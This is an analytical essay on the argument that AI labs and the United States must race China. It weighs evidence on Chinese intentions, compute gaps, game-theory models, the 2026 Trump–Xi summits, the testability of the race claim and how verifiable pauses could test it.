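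Some signs suggest that China may be racing the United States to build advanced AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build artificial general intelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The state-run Global Times also describes a race. In September, its article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reported from a new supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, which the newspaper called the country's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI processors.

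The Chinese government's plans are less ambitious. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry, and Transformer found no mention in it of general AI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

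Published plans are weak evidence of a government's intentions, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its programme. The absence of pooled computing power is better evidence, because a government determined to build superintelligence with scarce chips would have to gather them in a few places, which is hard to hide. But the Chinese government could change course quickly if it came to share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, and the advances of the past six months may have given it a reason to.

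Beijing responded to the pacing proposal with hostility. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Guo was answering a man who wants to keep advanced chips out of China and had just called a Chinese lead a grave danger. He did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down and asked it to do the same, so his reply is poor evidence for the continuation premise.

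American policy may also affect what China does. In a security dilemma, each country arms to protect itself and the other takes this as a threat, so both end up less safe. Transformer reported a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they find it implausible that China is certain to do so, and they think diplomacy and deterrence could influence the outcome.

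### How far behind China is

The gap between the two countries' models is fairly small. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and gave export controls as one reason for it. Another is a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of someone else's. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

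The gap in computing power is much larger. In November, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. It identified the cooling units on the site's roofs in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three of the four main buildings appeared to be running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips. Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

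That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they expect to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

National figures also show a wide gap, and they include chips spread over many buildings, which a comparison of two sites can miss. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts US AI computing power at nine times China's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

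China can also rent computing power in foreign data centres that use chips it cannot buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote use at the equivalent of a million H100s this year, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Export controls therefore limit what Chinese firms can own more than what they can use, although foreign governments could cut off their access to rented computing power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could also help it narrow the gap.

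Parrack argues that the nine-to-one advantage in computing power matters more than the few months between American and Chinese models. Once AI does most AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments, and it would keep those chips during a slowdown. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American labs go on competing. If five American labs split the American computing power equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. This much smaller margin would shrink further if export controls failed during the slowdown.

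Ordinary safety rules would barely affect these figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing power by perhaps 1% to 2%. A 2% reduction would leave a 9.8-fold advantage.

A delay is different because it uses up time. In one model, the 60-day speed limit delays superintelligence by about four months, which is shorter than a nine-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would exceed that lead unless Chinese progress also slowed. It probably would slow somewhat, since Chinese labs learn so much from American models. The replacement premise is therefore a weak objection to a short slowdown but a much stronger one to a slowdown of several years, for which the United States would probably need China's agreement.

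If Amodei's own estimates are right, American firms also have some room for caution. In January he wrote that China was "several years behind" in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### What harm, and from whom

People who say a Chinese lead would be worse mostly fear domination by a one-party state that censors and closely monitors its citizens. This fear is reasonable, but a better chatbot would not be enough to let China dominate the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy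 and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

Bauschard's last question is the hardest for supporters of racing to answer, because AI powerful enough to let one country rule the others would also be the most dangerous AI to lose control of. An escaped system would threaten Americans and Chinese alike. Someone who worries mainly about escape should compare how careful the two countries' developers are, rather than how their governments treat dissidents.

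Nobody has made that comparison well. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But leaders can make such statements without acting on them. Moonshot's record is mixed, since it filtered its training data but then published the model's weights. The comparison premise is well supported if the danger is a government misusing AI it controls, but there is little evidence for or against it if the danger is AI that nobody controls.

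### Whether racing serves a country's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and think its supporters have the payoffs wrong. Besides a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, they list four ways in which advanced AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to address the others. Racing also leaves less time to guard against any of them.

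*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further and argues that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. As Mateusz summarises it, the report grants supporters of racing that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a country that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. Haste would also make both sides more likely to lose control of their systems, and victory would put enormous power in a few hands, which could destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect. Each country should therefore prefer that neither races.

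Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against anyone who treats a decisive advantage purely as a prize. It is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because they act on the dangers they believe in. A president who thinks AI is safe and war unlikely may see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues built a model in May 2026 to find out when a moratorium would suit both the United States and China. Each country either races, with a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, or pauses to make safety its priority. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be far greater. Which of four situations arises also depends on how far ahead the leading country is, how much better winning is than losing, and how certain both countries are that superintelligence can be built.

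| Situation | When it arises | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both think a catastrophe would be so costly that racing gains them almost nothing | Both pause |
| Trust | Both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but each fears that the other will cheat | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the other sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the other races |
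| Preemption | Both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, especially when they are almost level | Both race |

A rough calculation, simpler than the paper's, shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for racing to lose on average. If a country sure to win by racing has an 85% chance of enjoying its victory and a 15% chance of suffering the catastrophe, the catastrophe must be more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Few people who take extinction seriously would put the ratio that low. In the full model, a pause also becomes easier if coming second is less of a disaster, or if both countries are moderately unsure that they could win a sprint.

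Opponents of a slowdown fear subversion, in which the United States pauses while China races. In the model, however, the leader pauses because that is its own best choice. A large American lead is therefore a reason to be careful, and the pressure to race is greatest when the countries are nearly level. But each country in the model chooses only once. During a long pause, the lead would shrink, and both countries could end up racing.

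Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect that room to grow as people come to see AI as more dangerous, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which ran the campaign for a ban. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the October paper with Rendall, so these replies are less independent than they may look.

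### Who promoted the race

People who stood to gain from the idea of a race with China have promoted it for almost a decade. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors when he testified about a scandal over Facebook users' data.

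The heads of two defence companies, Alexandr Wang (then at Scale AI) and Alex Karp of Palantir, also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay came out. It manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would profit from the build-out he had called for.

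Companies also use the Chinese threat to argue for policies they already favoured, even when those policies are opposites. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that democracies stay ahead, and its paper on what 2028 might look like describes the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

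The story may still be true. An arms manufacturer can warn of an enemy that really exists, and some of these people plainly believe what they say. But if someone would warn of a Chinese threat whether or not there was one, the warning is not evidence of a threat, and neither is the number of people who repeat it. Satellite images, chip sales and how the Chinese government uses its own computers are better evidence when they are reported by people who do not profit from the answer. The same caution applies to China, which has an interest in denying that it is racing, and to the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that helped to shape the first American export controls.

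### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face would lead to a call.

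Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI.

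The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

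Even if both countries keep this promise, companies can still develop AI as fast as they like, because the promise covers only military use. Limiting the speed of development would require much closer checks than anything the summits produced. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the highest estimate in Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is almost four times the lowest. Photographs of the roof also can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training the next model.

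## Why the argument is hard to test

Satellite photographs can give outsiders a rough idea of what a rival has built, but they can't show what that rival would do if nobody were racing against it, and the race argument depends on the answer. This can make the argument seem unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. That complaint differs from two others. One is that nobody has yet made the observation that would count, in which case the argument may still pass a test later. The other is that people who hold the argument explain away whatever they see, in which case it may already have failed a test.

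### What the argument rules out

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, asked what observations a theory rules out. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the Sun would bend passing starlight, so astronomers could have refuted it by measuring a different amount during the 1919 eclipse.

The continuation premise would also be false if a developer stopped and its rivals stopped as a result. A delay of many years would refute Amodei's claim in January that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". Altman's remark in 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI is much harder to refute, because it sets no date. Popper pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that something will happen somewhere at some time. Such a claim is also of little use to a company, which needs to know whether stopping would delay powerful AI by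 six months or thirty years.

The conclusion is harder to test than the premises. It compares the chance of catastrophe if a developer continues with the chance if it stops, and the developer can do only one of the two. Doctors have the same problem with a single patient and solve it by comparing thousands of patients, but the AI race can't be repeated thousands of times.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, added that scientists rarely drop a theory after one bad result and usually change one of their other assumptions instead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. They tried the same thing with Mercury, but nobody found the planet they proposed. Lakatos thought changing an assumption to protect a theory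 was respectable if the change led to new predictions that came true.

Suppose a lab pauses, a rival announces that it is pausing too, and a supporter of racing says the rival must be training in secret. The supporter could well be right, and the defence is fair if they say where to look for evidence, such as the rival's electricity use or chip orders, and accept the result. But if they treat every clean inspection as proof that the rival hides things well, their claim cannot be tested.

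In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called a different argument unfalsifiable, the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The three critics, who founded Mechanize, accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The race argument does better by this standard because it makes predictions about companies that already exist.

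Readers of their essay replied that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable. A defender of racing can similarly argue that a rival willing to pause today might refuse once the prize is close. This is a reasonable doubt about any early test, but it also makes today's racing weak evidence of what rivals would do later, when the danger might be easier to see.

Some people do seem to keep making the argument no matter how it is answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which an opponent of a pause keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even after the supporter explains that China would pause too. Because the piece is satire and its author wants a global pause, it doesn't show how often this happens. The supporter also names two better objections, that China might refuse to pause or might agree and then cheat. Diplomats could test the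 first by making an offer, and inspectors could test the second.

### Why evidence about rivals is scarce

A lab that never stops never sees how its rivals would respond. Two kinds of rival look the same to it.

| | Rival that would race anyway | Rival that races only because this lab does |
|---|---|---|
| The lab races | Races | Races |
| The lab stops, and the rival can tell | Races | Slows or stops |

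Each month of racing adds observations only of what happens while firms race, so after years of it the continuation premise can feel well established without any new evidence for it.

Racing may also create the rival that is supposed to justify it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argued that American labs aimed their talk of a contest for permanent dominance at Washington, but that Beijing could hear it too. Chinese leaders who believed it would have good reason to speed up their own work, or to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, possibly by moving against Taiwan. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but called such talk a self-fulfilling prophecy.

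As evidence, Werner pointed out that China had answered American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and had announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. The metal restrictions look like retaliation. The fund is more ambiguous, because it was the third of its kind in a decade and China plainly wanted its own chips before the AI race began. People can therefore cite the fund as proof either that China was always racing or that America provoked it.

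Secrecy makes the argument even harder to test. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. According to a Chinese news report, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, the essay also explained why a pause would be hard to check: training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continues while others pause may take the lead.

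Two months later, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had built an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its best public model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Before that disclosure, a competitor judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its progress.

The race gives labs a good reason for such secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may have been the right decision, but it hides some of the best evidence about how close the race is.

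When a company holds back, others may not believe it. 龙 describes critics who saw Anthropic's limits on its Mythos model as marketing, a way to boast about the model while refusing to sell it. One popular stock commentator took the June essay to mean that everyone else should stop and let Anthropic lead, and predicted that such statements would make every country invest in AI. According to a comment under the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire*, a halt by a single company or country "is not credible without assurances". A rival that doubts a pause is real will carry on, and the lab that paused may then wrongly conclude that nothing could have persuaded the rival to stop.

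Even a lab's own account of what competition allows can be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus Anthropic filed in October as saying that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run and pausing general releases, without waiting for other companies. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, Anthropic could slow down more freely than it told investors.

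### Three written conditions

Promises that depend on what rivals do should provide some evidence, because in each one a company states when it would change course. Three are specific enough to examine: Appendix A, OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals' releases, and the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed first.

| Condition | What would trigger it | Who could tell | Known use |
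|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix A, when Anthropic leads | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Anthropic knows its own position but has to estimate its rivals' | None |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anyone can see a release, and outsiders can test the safeguards | None |
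| OpenAI's charter | A safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to artificial general intelligence first | OpenAI decides | None |

Anthropic admits in Appendix A that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also judges whether a model is "highly capable", a term it redefined in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI that only keeps progress from slowing down does not meet the part of the definition based on the pace of progress, even if progress would be far slower without it. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

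This autumn's events support that. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a big acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. This is compatible with the declaration, which rested on forecasts about future models. But Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts.

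The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic estimate also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Outside review came late. Anthropic's August report described its position on 15 July. On 5 November, 113 days later, METR published its finding that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could gain a significant lead and lose it before any outsider confirmed it. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report and had not used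 it. Even a reviewer who read the full report would lack the equivalent information about Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic has not publicly said that any Appendix A scenario applies. Its delays this autumn are the kind the first scenario would require, but the company presented them as voluntary.

OpenAI's clause is easier to observe because it depends on a public release. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, outsiders could measure how well the model hacked and how easily they could remove its safeguards. OpenAI could plausibly have called it a high-risk system with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's own. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so its silence suggests that it has not used the clause, unless it has loosened something without saying so. The clause would not apply if a rival used a dangerous model only inside its own company.

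The charter is the least testable of the three. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Somebody has to forecast when another project will build such systems and judge whether that project shares OpenAI's values and cares enough about safety. A company that accepts the comparison premise already believes its rivals are worse, and uses this belief to justify racing. As long as it holds the belief, no rival can qualify and the promise cannot take effect.

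OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board, just after dismissing Altman, had approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic and that he had declined. But the board was looking for a new chief executive, and nothing suggests that it thought Anthropic was about to build artificial general intelligence.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had built artificial general intelligence, because commercial rights depended on the answer. The charter raises a very similar question, and OpenAI could have offered independent verification for that too.

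### The German bomb and the missile gap

Sometimes evidence about a rival does emerge. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. By the end of April 1945 the mission had also captured Germany's small experimental reactor.

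The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than they did then. They tested a bomb ten weeks after the surrender, and the United States dropped two on Japan that August.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he heard that Germany had given up its own bomb project. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to wait until after the test to join the debate about its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and were willing to put off the debate until peace returned.

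Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, and many of the scientists had not heard what Alsos found. Still, the claim that had launched the project could be tested, investigators found it was false, and the work went on for other reasons. Labs also have other reasons to continue, including revenue, curiosity and the benefits they expect from AI. A lab that says it is racing only because of its rivals should therefore say in advance what it would do if those rivals turned out to be far behind. Anthropic does this in Appendix A, although it is hard to tell when the appendix applies.

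American fears of a missile gap came from overestimating the Soviet missile force. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so their photographs could not rule out missiles elsewhere.

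Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The photographs could clearly show that the forecast was wrong because it gave a number and a date, and because missile sites were large enough to see from space.

The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had driven the other's. By then the Soviet Union really was building missiles quickly, so the mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to start a real arms race.

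### Believing that rivals would follow

People who want one lab to stop have the same problem with evidence. If one lab paused and no rival followed, they could say that the pause was too short or too quiet, or that rivals had not believed it. Any of these explanations might be true. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, did not believe Nixon when he ended the US biological weapons programme. But if supporters would not accept any failed pause as evidence against their claim, it is as hard to test as the race argument they criticise.

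Supporters of stopping could also be wrong to count a rival's delay as imitation. If a rival delayed its next model after one firm stopped, the cause might be an accident, a shortage of chips, or an order or request from its government, as when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks people who dismiss the danger of uncontrolled AI what would change their minds. Both sides of the argument about rivals could answer the same question, preferably before they know how things turn out.

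### Observations that would count

The most direct test is a pause of fixed length. A lab might announce that it will start no large training run for 60 days and let embedded evaluators confirm that it hasn't. Irving's pause, which ends if nobody joins, would work well. Before the pause, supporters and critics would publish predictions of which rivals would follow and how likely that was. They would also have to agree on what counted as following, such as delaying a planned run by at least 30 days. An independent group should probably set these terms, because a lab that names its rivals could seem to be inviting them to collude.

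One pause could change a reasonable person's mind about whether rivals respond to pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks rivals are equally likely to be responsive or stubborn. Responsive rivals would follow a pause 60% of the time, while stubborn ones would appear to follow 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons.

| | Chance that rivals are responsive | Chance that they would follow the next pause |
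|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 33% |
| If nobody follows | 30% | 21% |
| If rivals follow | 92% | 56% |

In the earlier example of a lab with a 40% chance of finishing first, pausing was safer if rivals had a more than 27% chance of following. This observer would favour pausing at first but change sides if nobody followed. But the test works only if rivals can see that the pause is real. If they can't, even rivals willing to pause will carry on, and the observer will learn little about them.

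Anthropic's present delay is a weak version of this test. Anthropic did not ask any rival by name to join, and it is still doing plenty of other work, so it would prove little if rivals did not respond. People could make the test more useful by writing down now what they expect OpenAI and Google to do before Anthropic resumes pretraining in January.

Other observations would bear on the remaining premises.

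| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Rivals keep to their schedules during a pause they can verify | A rival delays a large run and restarts when the pause ends |
| Replacement | Rivals soon match capabilities that the leader has kept secret | Rivals fall behind when they have no leader to copy |
| Comparison | Evaluators with equal access find weaker controls at the likely successors | They find little difference, or find that the successors are more careful |
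| Influence | Safety methods developed on older models fail on the newest ones | Researchers outside the frontier labs do equally useful work on older or shared models |

The replacement premise depends partly on whether rivals could have copied the leader. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months, but OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. A lab that stopped would no longer provide such hints. To measure how fast rivals advance without these hints, each lab could give an evaluator dated test results for its unreleased models, which the evaluator would publish a year later. The results would show who had been ahead, and by how long, without helping anyone catch up in the meantime. METR would be a natural choice of evaluator because it already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

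To test the comparison premise, evaluators would have to run the same checks at every lab, preferably after each lab has predicted its own results. Counting reported accidents would be unfair, because a lab that looks harder for accidents and publishes more of them will seem more dangerous than one that keeps quiet. If a lab claimed to be the careful one but refused to give evaluators the same access as other labs did, outsiders would have good reason to discount the claim.

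Some historical evidence supports the influence premise. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research was poor before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers had no general system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. This is good evidence that safety researchers need capable models, but not that they need the newest ones or have to build them themselves. A pause today would leave them with models far stronger than GPT-3.

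In a better test, two groups of researchers would work on the same safety problem, one using the latest model and the other using a model a year older. Evaluators would then try both groups' methods on the next model, without knowing which group had produced each method. If the methods worked about equally well, a lab could give up its place at the frontier and lose little of its safety research.

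## How the argument changes with the size of the firm

Most AI companies have no place at the frontier to give up. Some of them still defend their work in the same terms as the leading labs, but what happens when a firm stops depends a great deal on where it stood. Five kinds of firm cover most of the range:

- the leader, which has the most capable model
- a close follower, which is weeks or a few months behind
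- an open-weight maker, which publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and usually trails the leader by some months
- a newcomer, which has raised a lot of money but has no frontier model
- a builder, which sells a product, such as a legal assistant, that runs on another company's model

| | Continuation | Replacement | Comparison | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Uncertain, since rivals would notice if it stopped | Likely within weeks or months | Matters most here | Strong |
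| Close follower | Likely, though the leader might ease off | True already, because the leader is ahead | Matters if it might overtake | Fairly strong |
| Open-weight maker | Likely | Likely for the model, less certain for publishing it | Weak, because users can remove safeguards | Mixed, though researchers can study its models |
| Newcomer | Nearly certain | True already | Rests on a forecast about itself | Weak until it catches up |
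| Builder | Nearly certain | True already | Hardly applies | Comes from what it buys |

The continuation and replacement premises are easier to believe for smaller firms. No frontier lab would cancel a training run because a start-up without a model had closed. But this doesn't help the start-up's case, because if the frontier moves at the same speed whether the firm stays or goes, its staying doesn't make anyone safer. The firm would also need the comparison premise, but a company that sells a legal assistant isn't keeping a reckless lab out of the lead.

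Mechanize, a small company that makes training environments for other firms' models, has relied on these two premises almost alone. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), its founders argued that the full automation of work is inevitable, so people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to. If that is true, a worried employee has little reason to resign, but it gives them no reason to hasten automation either. The founders want to hasten it because they expect it to bring great benefits, and someone who fears a catastrophe can reject that expectation without making any claim about rivals.

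The comparison premise matters most for the leader because the next firm would take its place. A careful follower has to overtake the leader before its care can affect who builds the most powerful AI first, and trying to do so gives the leader a reason to hurry. A builder, as a customer, can move its spending to the lab with the best safety record and tell the others why, much as Amodei asks new recruits to do. It doesn't need its own model to do this.

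### How much an exit delays the frontier

Suppose, using invented dates, that the leading firm will build a dangerous kind of AI in month 12, a close follower in month 14, an open-weight developer in month 17 and a newcomer in month 30.

| Who stops | First to build it | Delay | Lead over the next firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | None | 2 months |
| Leader | Month 14 | 2 months | 3 months |
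| Follower | Month 12 | None | 5 months |
| Open-weight maker | Month 12 | None | 2 months |
| Newcomer | Month 12 | None | 2 months |
| Leader and follower | Month 17 | 5 months | 13 months |

If the leader stops and the next firm keeps to its own schedule, the frontier is delayed by at most about the leader's lead, which here is two months. The delay would be shorter if the leader's staff and chips went to its rivals. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, and if either company stopped, others would want much of that capacity. The delay would be longer if the followers had been learning from the leader's releases.

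The follower's exit does not delay the frontier, but it extends the leader's lead from two months to five. The leader could use the extra time for safety, or feel less pressure to cut corners. Gan's main calculation, in which each additional lab makes the others race harder, also suggests that an exit would reduce this pressure. Once the follower has gone, the leader's exit would also delay the frontier by five months instead of two. Anyone who judges each exit by itself will therefore undervalue the follower's exit.

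### The gaps in late 2026

Public scores suggest that the leading firm now has a very short lead. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on it with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out that month with 166, the same score as a model Anthropic had released about six weeks earlier.

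Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November with a score of 174, according to a later issue of the same newsletter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Open-weight models have trailed on this index by an average of eight points and four months this year, and at that rate five points corresponds to about two and a half months. But OpenAI had drawn level by 26 November, according to Parekh, so Anthropic's public lead lasted at most 17 days. OpenAI had presumably been preparing its next model all along.

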